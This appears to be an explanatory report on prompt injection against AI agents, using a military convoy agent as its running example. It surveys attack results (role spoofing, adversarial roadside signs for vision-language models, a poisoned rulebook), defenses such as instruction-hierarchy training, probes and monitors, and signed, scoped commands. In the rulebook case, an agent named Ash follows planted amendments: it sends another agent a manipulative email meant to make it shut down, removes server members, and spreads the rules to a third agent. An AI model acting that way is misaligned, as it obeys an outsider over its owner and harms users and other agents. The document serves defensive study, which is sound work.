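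| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

The 103.6% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error of 100%, so it doesn't mean that the model follows injected requests more readily than the user's. The ratio also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Opus 5 has the highest ratio in the table but carried out fewer injected requests than Sonnet 5, because it also refused most of these requests when the user made them. It resisted attacks by judging the request rather than recognizing the sender. That would help little with a convoy, where the adversary's request (take the river road)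 is one that the agent follows every day when its real commander makes it.

The second test by Edelman and colleagues comes closer to this case. They built a set of routine tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and drew both the user's task and the adversary's from it, so an injected task was no more suspicious in itself than a real one. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 98.5% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The lowest rate was 72.5%, against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done badly in AgentDojo.

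The attacker in these tests had considerable freedom. Edelman and colleagues let the injected text contain any characters and reach the model unchanged, although the tokenizer still prevented it from producing real reserved tokens. Many real tools escape their output, rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that text can't appear to end early. AgentDojo does this by default, using the YAML format. The attacker also imitated the model's answer to the user's real request, which would require some idea of what the user had asked.

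Restoring the escaping weakened the attack but did not stop it. GPT-5.4's ratio fell to 86.6% with YAML and 82.6% with JSON. Opus 5 resisted the attack in YAML, but its ratio was 83.6% in JSON. The choice of file format therefore determined whether Opus 5 resisted the attack, and few operators would think of that choice as a security decision.

### Signs in front of a camera

A convoy truck or drone might carry a vision-language model, which takes camera images as well as text. Anyone who can put up a sign along the route can then add text to the model's input without needing access to a network or document.

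In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well such signs work. They assumed an attacker who can't touch or hack the vehicle but knows its task and the instructions its model has received. A language model proposed short phrases, and software tried them on a set of images. A search program then chose among the more promising phrases and adjusted the colors. The targets were two models that are now old, GPT-4o and the small open model InternVL2.5 8B.

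The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the attacker's preferred output, with and without a sign. For the first three tasks, the researchers tested the model on images they had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone picks a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
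| Drone looks for a police car (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car chooses its next action (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot vehicle, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot vehicle, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the images used to design the signs, the rates for GPT-4o were almost the same: 72.8% for landing, 92.0% for the police car and 81.8% for driving. InternVL's were 66.4%, 92.5% and 54.7%. An attacker targeting GPT-4o therefore doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will see.

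The drone tasks used simulated scenes, the driving task used images from a public dataset, and the last two rows come from a small robot vehicle in a laboratory, with signs printed on paper. None of these systems was a fielded weapon or military vehicle. Burbano and colleagues also flew the landing task in a simulator with changing light and camera shake. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

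In one robot test, GPT-4o noted that moving forward might cause a collision but still followed the sign, citing it as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. In other simulated tests, described in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) used text on walls and other surfaces to compromise all six vision-language models they tried.

Simpler signs work less often. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put plain printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. They then showed photographs of the scene to three models. Some notes were written as messages from an operator or a safety system. Across all the notes, the attack succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Burbano and colleagues saw a similar effect in the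 landing task, where the attack succeeded 25.5% of the time with GPT-4o before they tuned the signs' appearance.

Spelling out the rules for the robot did not help. When Samarakoon and colleagues gave Gemini the full sorting rule instead of a simple command to put a fruit in the blue basket, attacks on it succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 21.3%. The models mentioned the note in almost every case where they obeyed it, so they had seen that the instruction came from a piece of paper on the table.

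A robot can't protect itself by ignoring all written text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it! (2026)* describes a robot arm that used GPT-4o. The arm ignored a genuine handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was wet, but stopped work because of irrelevant words in a nearby artwork.

Burbano and colleagues consider authentication a poor general defense because it requires a closed list of trusted people, and a vehicle on a public street may have to obey a road worker it has never met. A military unit is better placed because it has such a list, and its vehicles could refuse to take any orders from signs. But some of the most effective signs made false claims instead of giving orders. The one on the rooftop said the roof was safe, and the one in the police car task labelled the wrong car. Checking who may command the drone would not expose these false claims.

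### A rulebook that changed after the agent accepted it

Each attack described so far aimed at one task. The tenth case study of *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week test of agents on Discord, shows how planted text can become a lasting source of orders. A researcher named Negev, who did not own the agent Ash, suggested that the two of them write a "constitution" of rules for running the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, a site for sharing code and text, where Negev could still edit it.

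Negev later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. One was a security test day, on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When somebody asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash read the new rules and sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email meant to make it shut down. Negev also added a list of banned members with invented reasons. When asked to enforce the list, Ash removed people from the server, including a researcher on the project.

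Without being asked, Ash then sent the link to a third agent, Jarvis, and explained what the document was for. Shapira and colleagues point out that this extended the attacker's reach to another agent. If Jarvis had adopted the rules on Ash's recommendation, Negev would not have had to persuade Jarvis of anything.

In the same project, the agent rejected a researcher's cruder attempts, which used fake configuration commands, invented authority tags, encoded text and an image of written instructions. Ash's constitution was harder to recognize as an attack because Ash had helped to write it and the harmful parts came later, as amendments to rules it had already accepted. These are single cases in an experimental setup, so they can't show which approach works more often.

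Military units also rely on standing documents, such as route restrictions and lists of closed bridges, and an agent would need to consult the current version. If the convoy agent stores only a link, anyone who can edit the page can change the agent's rules without sending it a message. Operators could store a hash of the approved text and have software outside the model check the page against it before each use. This check would have exposed Negev's holidays as unapproved changes, but only if approval had to come from Ash's owner rather than from Ash.

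## How well do training and detection keep injected orders out?

Operators can check a standing rulebook against a hash because they know its correct text in advance, but they can't do this for a road report, which is different every time. Most defenses against planted text therefore depend on a model to recognize orders the agent should ignore. Developers either train the agent's own model to do this or add a detector that checks what the agent reads.

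### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI ranks the roles in a model's input in the order system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express this ranking as a set of acceptable responses that shrinks as the model works down the list. Let B be the responses still allowed, and C the responses that would satisfy the next role's instructions:

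- new B = B ∩ C, if at least one response is in both
- new B = B, if none is

The brigade's rules limit the convoy agent to plans that keep the trucks a safe distance apart. The major's order narrows these to plans that use the north bridge. The line planted in the road report is an instruction to take the river road. None of the remaining plans uses that road, so the agent should ignore the instruction.

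Read literally, this rule allows planted instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. Suppose the planted line instead asks the agent to email the route to an outside address. The agent can do that and still send the convoy over the north bridge, so the rule allows the email unless a higher-ranked message forbids it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) defines conflict more broadly, to include any action outside the scope that higher-ranked principals authorized. That covers the email, but the model now has to judge how far the major's authorization extends, which the major probably never wrote down.

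IH-Challenge, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is a set of tasks for training models to apply the ranking. The training works like this:

1. A task contains a high-ranked instruction that a short program can check, such as never revealing a certain PIN, and a blank for a lower-ranked message.
2. A second language model, which has no safety guardrails, writes a message to fill the blank. It tries the message on the model in training, gets the program's grade and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries.
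3. The model in training answers the final message several times.
4. The program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that answers like the successful ones become more likely.

The grader is a program because a language model judge can be fooled, and training would then reward whatever fooled it. The model could also learn to refuse anything that mentions a password, so some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on tests for needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. An agent trained without them would be slightly harder to hijack but much more likely to refuse legitimate orders.

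The full training raised the average robustness across 16 tests of GPT-5-Mini, a small, old model, from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test.

A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a model will fare against an adversary who learns from failure. Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 remote workers to attack the model and revise their attempts. Those who succeeded at a given task shared a bounty, usually $510.

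| Model under attack | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor on its output | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training made the attackers' work harder, but they still succeeded on more than one task in ten. They were ordinary remote workers with varied backgrounds, and a state's specialists would presumably do better. When Guo and colleagues instead trained a language model to attack the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacking model's success rate kept rising during training.

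### Where models still break the ranking

To follow the hierarchy, a model has to find the relevant instructions, decide which one prevails, and act on that decision. Kariyappa and Suh read the written reasoning of three models to see which step failed first.

How the models failed depended on the model and the task. As conversations got longer, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B increasingly overlooked the higher-ranked instruction. On tests that involved protecting secrets, Qwen usually found both instructions but chose the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reached the right decision in its reasoning but then broke the rule. In one failure of this kind, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing an access code, but the model then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode that contained the access code.

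Models can become much less likely to follow an earlier instruction as a conversation gets longer. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma to answer only in English and later asked it for a reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time when there was one unrelated exchange in between, but never when there were eight. When asked directly whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it still answered correctly almost every time, even in the long conversations. A convoy agent near the end of a shift might therefore break a rule from that morning and still be able to identify the violation if prompted to check.

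Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two monitors that use the same model as the agent. An input monitor looks for conflicts while the agent is working on its answer. If it finds one, the software discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. An output monitor reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. On GPT-5.3, the output monitor cut violations of rules about the form of an answer by 86% when the attacks were fixed. When an attacking model could revise its message up to eight times, the input monitor did best, cutting violations by 45%.

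The input monitor had detected almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, but the agent restarted with the warning in its input and broke the rule anyway. If the software had stopped the agent instead of warning it, most of those attacks would have failed. Stopping to check a convoy order with the major seems worth the delay.

### Training on one attack leaves others working

Edelman and colleagues tested whether training a model against misleading content also protects it against fake markers, and vice versa. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on misleading content and another on fake markers, then asked each which role a passage came from. The table gives the share of correct answers on attacks neither copy had seen in training.

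| Attack | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Edelman and colleagues found a possible reason in a tiny two-layer model. After training on ordinary conversations, the model identified roles from content and ignored fake markers. They then trained it on messages with misleading content, and it learned to use the markers instead. But it did not distinguish real markers from fakes, so an attack that had previously failed began to work. The training data contained no fake markers, so a model that relied on every marker would score just as well as one that relied only on real ones.

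Developers could train models on both kinds of attack, and Edelman and colleagues accept that this may stop the ones they studied. But they worry that a model can learn to handle every training example without learning the correct rule, and an adversary needs only one example that the developers left out.

Training a model on more examples of attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study that trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the output of two automated attack tools. One tool had produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was hijacked more often by new attacks, up to 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection mostly contained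 more versions of the same attacks. The rates come from only 40 tasks, chosen because they were easy to attack, but the pattern appeared in three of the study's four setups.

The same researchers built a training system called PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average in AgentDojo, the test environment of office tasks. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded at up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

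### Comparing the model's view with the true role

Unlike most detectors, a detector for role spoofing has access to the correct answer, because the software that assembles the input records which text came from a tool. If that software could also find out which role the model assigns to the text, any mismatch would reveal the attack.

Edelman and colleagues tried to detect injections by quoting passages back to two models and asking whether the user had sent them. This exposed every successful injection until the attacker added a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool. Detection then fell to 0% with Gemma 4 31B and 25% with Qwen3.5-27B.

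A linear probe, the kind of classifier that Ye and colleagues used, avoids the question. For each token, it multiplies the model's activity values by fixed weights and adds them up:

- score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activity values, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score means the model is representing the token as something other than tool output. If any token in a tool's output scores above a threshold, the software flags the whole output. Using the highest score rather than the average prevents an attacker from hiding a fake order in pages of harmless text.

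Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on conversations filled with random tokens under the correct role markers, so the probes could not learn what an attack looks like or how users tend to write. These probes outperformed ones trained on actual injections.

On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the injections with no false alarms. The test counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. The clean material consisted of 2,156 runs and conversations, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.14%. At that rate, a convoy agent that reads 1,000 documents a day might stop for a false alarm about once a day, which a brigade could probably tolerate.

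The probe detects only role spoofing. If the model correctly represents a planted line as part of the road report but follows it anyway, the probe has no mismatch to detect. It would also miss a false statement that the north bridge has collapsed. Edelman and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool the probe itself, which an adversary with a copy of the model could develop. Running the probe also requires access to the model's internal activity, so a unit that rents a closed model would depend on the developer to run it. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses related probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

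### Secret marks that the model has to read

Another approach is to mark genuine orders with something that an adversary can't guess. *FATH* (2024), by Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues, was an early attempt that put secret tags around text from different sources and gave the model rules for treating each tag. An adversary who didn't know the secret could not write the right tag into a road report.

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader framework along these lines. Their software computes a hash from a message's content, origin and other details, and puts it in the tags around the message. The input also includes instructions for the model to distrust external content and, by default, not to follow instructions from tools. Software can also check the hashes before the model reads anything and reject messages whose hashes don't match.

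That software check is useful against tampering, but it can't detect an injection that was in the document from the start. In an example from the A2AS paper, a tool fetches a week's emails, one containing a malicious instruction, and the software puts the batch in a tag with a hash. The hash is correct because these are the emails the tool returned. Only the model's judgment keeps it from obeying the instruction. Neelou and colleagues write that the framework significantly reduces successful attacks, but they give no measurements and acknowledge that models may interpret its rules differently.

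An authentication tag is much weaker protection when a language model interprets it than when software checks it. Software compares two values and gets the same result regardless of the surrounding text. A language model can't reliably compute a hash, so it can mistake a made-up tag for a real one. Even when the model has the right secret to compare with, the adversary's text also influences its output. If that text can make the model ignore the rule about tags, the adversary may not need to guess the secret.

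In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) report that they broke FATH. They argue that because a model's verdicts "remain probabilistic", cryptographic checks belong in ordinary software outside the model.

### Failure rates in the companies' own tests

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, from indirect attacks, which arrive in material an agent reads. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol failed against 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones in October. For GPT-6 Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August failure rates of about 0.05%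 and 3.77%. An order planted in a road report is an indirect attack, so the relevant figure for the convoy agent is 2.87%, or about one attempt in 35.

Attack success rates against Anthropic's models depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed every time in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Later models improved on harder coding tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports that attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic states that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection test by the security company Gray Swan.

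The security company PromptArmor writes in *FrontierBreach* that its own benchmark is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in making its benchmark look demanding. If the claim is true, the other benchmarks recorded no successful attacks partly because their attacks were too weak.

The companies use different attacks and tasks, so their models can't be ranked by these success rates. The rates are also far lower than those for role spoofing on routine tasks, probably because many injection tests use requests that look harmful enough for a model to refuse.

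### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

A state that wants to divert a convoy can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

- P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.5%. The agent resists any single attempt with probability 0.995 and all of 200 attempts with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the adversary has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% for indirect attacks, the adversary would have even odds of at least one success after 24 attempts. To keep the total risk from 200 attempts below 1%, the agent could fail no more than about once in 20,000 attempts.

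Real attempts are not independent. A single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, so independent attacks would have had a 79% chance of at least one success by the eighth try. In the test, the success rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th try, and with safeguards it was 57.1% at that point. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some situations and almost never in others, so repeating them helped less than the formula predicts. But an adversary who learns from each failure can raise the odds of the next attempt, as the paid attackers in the OpenAI study tried to do.

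Operators can limit how many injections an adversary gets to try, as well as how often each one succeeds. If the brigade blocks a source of reports after three detected injections, an adversary with a 0.5% chance per attempt has about a 1.5% chance of success through that source. This works only if the brigade detects the failed attempts and acts on them. A state could get around the limit by spreading its 200 attempts across 100 units that use the same model, so no unit sees more than two. If the model is open, or somebody has stolen a copy, the adversary can also test injections in private, and the brigade may see only the one that works.

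## How is a command signed, and what does the signature prove?

If an injection fools a model once in 35 attempts, an adversary who keeps trying will get through. Repeated attempts help much less against a digital signature. Forging one in the widely used Ed25519 scheme without the private key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best published attack for ordinary computers, more than all the world's computers together could finish. But a signature covers only the contents of the signed message, and the major's order, "send convoy 7 over the north bridge before 18:00", lacks most of what the agent has to check.

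### The convoy order, field by field

Signing software on the major's laptop could turn the order into this record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Order | Send convoy 7 over the north bridge |
| Sender's key | Logistics officer, key 3 |
| Recipient | Convoy agent, 2nd Brigade |
| Sequence number | 412 |
| Issued | Monday, December 7, 2026, 14:00 |
| Expires | Monday, December 7, 2026, 18:00 |
| Scope | Route of convoy 7 only; north bridge, north road and mill road; at most 60 km/h |

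The software writes the record out as bytes, hashes and signs them, and sends the record and the signature together.

Both sides need the same rule for writing the record as bytes, known as a canonical encoding. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) warn in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that without one, it can become unclear what somebody authorized. For example, if the software joined the convoy number and the sequence number with no separator, order 412 for convoy 7 and order 12 for convoy 74 would both become "7412", and one signature would fit both orders.

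At the other end, a program called a verifier works through these steps:

1. Look up the public key that the brigade stored in advance for "logistics officer, key 3". A key that arrives with the message is no use by itself, because an adversary can sign with their own key and enclose the matching public one.
2. Rebuild the bytes and check the signature.
3. Check that the recipient is this agent.
4. Check that the sequence number is higher than the last one accepted from this key.
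5. Check that the order has not expired.
6. Check that the action is within the order's scope and the major's permissions.

If any step fails, the verifier rejects the order. If all succeed, it stores 412 as the last number accepted. It must never store a number from a message that failed, or an adversary could send a junk message numbered 9,999,999 and make the agent reject every genuine order after it.

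### Four attacks on the signed order

| Attack | What the adversary does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text | Changes "north" to "south" | The signature no longer matches |
| Replay | Records the order and sends it again at 16:00, after the convoy has crossed and returned | Sequence number: the agent has already accepted 412 |
| Redirection | Sends the order to another unit's agent, which also has a convoy 7 and accepts this major's key | Recipient |
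| Late delivery | Blocks the order on Monday and delivers it for the first time on Thursday | Expiry time |

The expiry time would not stop the replay at 16:00, because the order is valid until 18:00. The sequence number would not stop the late delivery, because the agent has never seen 412, and it might not stop the redirection, because the other unit's agent keeps its own count and may have reached only 300. The signature also protects the other fields, so the adversary can't get a replay accepted by changing 412 to 413.

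Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use a nonce, a value that appears only once, where the convoy order has a sequence number. An agent that uses nonces can accept orders out of sequence, but it has to store each nonce until the order expires. An agent that uses sequence numbers stores only one number per sender and rejects order 412 if 413 arrives first, which is safer when 413 replaces 412.

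Expiry times only work if the adversary can't change the agent's clock. If somebody feeds the agent a false GPS time and sets its clock back to Monday, the delayed order looks current again.

No field in an order can guarantee that it arrives. Suppose the major sends order 413 to cancel the crossing and the adversary jams the transmission. The agent still has a valid order 412 and sends the trucks. It will notice the gap in the numbering when 414 arrives, which may be too late. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk, and the major could also treat an order as undelivered until the agent returns a signed acknowledgement.

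### What "unforgeable" means

Cryptographers define security against forgery as a game between an adversary and a referee. The standard version is EUF-CMA, short for existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack:

1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary chooses messages, and the referee signs each of them. The adversary can study the signatures before choosing the next message.
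3. The adversary hands in one message with a signature.
4. The adversary wins if the signature is valid and the referee never signed that message.

A scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Even an enemy that tricked the major into signing a million orders of its choosing would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new one. "Existential" means that a valid signature on any new message counts as a win, even if the message is meaningless.

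Under the rules of the game, resending an old order isn't forgery, because the major did sign that message. The order therefore also needs a sequence number so the receiver can detect a replay. The guarantee doesn't cover theft of the private key either, because the adversary in the game never gets the key.

A signature's proof is also conditional. Dalugoda (2026) notes in *HDP*, a proposal for tracking orders between agents, that the security of Ed25519 follows from the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem on a particular curve. Solving that problem means computing the private key from the public one, and nobody has proved that this is hard.

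### Keeping the verdict out of the conversation

Suppose the brigade installs a verifier that reports its result by adding the line "signature valid, order from the logistics officer" to the model's input. An adversary can put the same line in a road report, and the agent might then obey a forged order that the verifier never checked.

The verifier should therefore reject orders that fail the check before they reach the model, and keep the fields of those that pass in a store that the model can't write to. When the model calls a tool, other software checks that store to decide whether to allow the call. The model's input can still include a note that order 412 passed, which helps with planning, as long as no permission depends on that note.

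*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system with the same division. A language model proposes operations, and ordinary software checks signatures and permissions at the boundary between the model and its tools, denying the operation if a check fails. Rewording an injection can change what the model proposes without making an invalid signature valid.

### Message signing on drones

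Some machines already check signed commands. MAVLink is a message format that drones and ground stations use to exchange commands and flight data. Its second version can add 13 bytes to each message, as MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes: one byte for the radio or network link, six for a timestamp and six for a signature. The sender computes the signature like this:

- signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + header + payload + checksum + link ID + timestamp)

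A random guess at the signature has a one in 2⁴⁸ chance of being correct, or about one in 281 trillion. The key may be the weaker point. It is 32 bytes long, but operators can generate it from a typed password. If they do, anyone who records signed messages can test likely passwords on their own computer.

The timestamp prevents replays. It counts in units of 10 microseconds from January 1, 2015, and must increase with every message. The drone discards a message if its timestamp is older than the last one from the same sender and link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own.

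A restart can weaken this protection. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, from the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, explains that the drone saves its latest timestamp during an orderly shutdown, but that most operators just pull the battery. The saved timestamp then usually dates from when the key was installed. Unless the drone gets the correct time from a clock or GPS, it may accept a recording of an old command. OWASP's *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* advises keeping timestamps across restarts for this reason.

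The drone and the ground station sign MAVLink messages with the same secret key, as does any camera or onboard computer that communicates with them. Each device can therefore sign messages in another's name, so a MAVLink signature is not a digital signature in the sense used for the major's order. PX4's developers state that a valid signature shows that some device with the key sent the message, but not which one. If a brigade gave its drones and its AI agent one shared key, it could not tell from a signature whether the major's ground station or the agent had ordered a drone to land.

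Signing is also optional, and PX4 leaves it off until somebody installs a key. Without a key, according to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, anyone who can send messages to the drone can upload a new mission, start or stop the motors, delete files or crash it. If an attacker installs a key before the operator does, the operator is locked out and has to remove the key file from the drone's memory card.

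PX4's developers chose this default to make development and testing easier. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) still lists it as a vulnerability, and *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The advisory lists the defense industry among the affected sectors but reports no known attacks. A military drone might be safe without MAVLink signing if its radio encrypts and authenticates everything, an alternative that PX4's developers accept.

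Signing leaves some gaps. The drone still accepts a few unsigned messages, such as the "heartbeat" that announces a device's presence, and eavesdroppers can read everything. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, anyone who plugs a USB cable into that autopilot can connect without the key and switch signing off. OWASP describes the security features of both autopilots as thoroughly tested, but PX4's own guide, which is the better source on PX4's code, warns that nobody has audited its signing code.

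### Passing an order down a chain of agents

Suppose the convoy agent leaves the details of the route to a separate navigation agent. The convoy agent writes a new order for it, which the major's signature doesn't cover. The navigation agent needs to verify that the new order derives from the major's order and doesn't exceed it.

Rajagopalan and Rao's answer is the authenticated prompt, an instruction that carries its own ancestry and limits:

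- prompt = (text, ID, parent, policy, signature)

The "parent" field identifies the instruction the agent derived this one from. The policy lists allowed and denied resources, along with other constraints. The signature covers all these fields, and each derived prompt also includes the text of the original request.

The policy of a derived prompt follows a fixed rule:

- new policy = parent's policy ∩ tool's policy ∩ organization's policy

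The software allows a resource only if all three policies allow it, denies it if any of them does, and applies the strictest constraint. For the navigation agent's order, this might give:

| Policy | Allowed for convoy 7 | Denied | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major's order (parent) | North bridge, north road, mill road | None | 60 km/h |
| Routing tool | All roads and bridges in the sector | None | 80 km/h |
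| Brigade (organization) | All roads and bridges in the sector | Mill road | 50 km/h |
| Navigation agent's order | North bridge, north road | Mill road | 50 km/h |

The tool and the brigade both allow the south bridge, but the navigation agent can't use it because the major's order doesn't include it. The major did list mill road, but the agent can't use that either because the brigade has closed it to trucks. If the navigation agent passes part of the job to a third agent, the third agent's permissions will be the same or narrower. An intersection contains only what is in every set being intersected, so no number of handoffs can add a permission.

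If a line in a road report fools the convoy agent into ordering the river road, the agent's software still signs the order, so the signature is valid. The inherited policy blocks the order because the river road isn't on the major's list. But a planted instruction to park convoy 7 on the north road until 17:00 would pass, since the major's order allows that road. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and they consider the need to write good policies its biggest limitation. They also offer an optional check in which a language model compares each derived prompt with the original request, but the result is only advisory.

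Two details would need to change for military use. First, the agent's software signs even the first prompt on behalf of a logged-in user, so the major's own signed order would have to replace that prompt. Second, in Rajagopalan and Rao's published checking procedure, the software verifies the calling agent's signature but takes the inherited policy from that agent's own request. This works if trusted software fills in the policy, but a compromised agent with its own key could insert a more permissive one unless the verifier also fetches the signed parent and compares them.

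Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected 100% of representative attacks in six categories, with no false alarms. They leave the full details of this evaluation to an appendix, so the figure is weak evidence about an adversary who adapts. The proof that permissions can't grow is the stronger result.

### Receipts and provenance tokens

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) focuses more on the operator, the company or unit that runs the agent. A user may approve one thing while the operator instructs the agent to do another. Under this protocol, before the agent starts, the user signs a receipt containing the allowed and denied actions, a time window, and a hash of the operator's instructions. The user's software then publishes the receipt to a log that nobody can alter. If the operator later changes the instructions, they no longer match the hash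 in the receipt.

Nelson bars natural language from the scope fields, so software can compare an action with the list without interpreting a sentence. An agent that delegates work issues a sub-receipt, which must stay within the scope of the parent receipt.

A receipt can also list trusted sources, such as "user", and the verifier rejects any action whose instruction came from elsewhere. As a defense against prompt injection, this depends on somebody labeling each action with its source, because a model's tool calls don't record whose text led to them. If the model supplies the label, an injection that fools the model also gets past the check.

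Dalugoda's Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) puts the whole history into one token. The issuer signs the name of the person who gave the order, the scope, an expiry time and a session number. Each agent that receives the token adds an entry, or hop, describing what it is about to do. Its signature covers everything before it:

- signature of hop n = Sign(key, [first signature, hop 1, …, hop n − 1, new hop])

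If someone deletes the convoy agent's hop, the navigation agent's signature no longer verifies. A verifier checks the version, expiry, first signature, numbering of hops, signature on each hop, maximum number of hops and session. Dalugoda puts the time to verify a chain of ten hops at under 2 milliseconds. The verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the session number and the current time, so it can work without a network connection. A unit whose radios the enemy is jamming would value working offline more than a public log.

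The token records what the person authorized but doesn't enforce it. A deceived agent can also add a genuine hop with a false description. In the current version, the issuer signs every hop with its own key, so the signature shows that the issuer recorded a handoff, not that a particular agent made it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version.

When agents have separate keys, one or both sides can sign a handoff. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways to record one. In two of them, only the receiving agent's side signs, so a thief with the navigation agent's key could claim that any other agent had delegated work to that agent. Only the third, which requires both sides to sign, rejected such claims.

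| | Authenticated prompts | Delegation receipts | HDP tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the original order | Agent's software | User | Issuer |
| Signs each handoff | Agent that derives the new prompt | Agent that delegates | Issuer, for now |
| Limits on later agents | Intersection of policies | Sub-receipt must fit its parent | Recorded but not enforced |
| Status | Research system | Individual draft, with code | Individual draft, with code |

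Nelson and Dalugoda have each submitted their protocols as drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and neither of these is a standard. Nelson's expires on December 15, 2026 unless somebody renews it.

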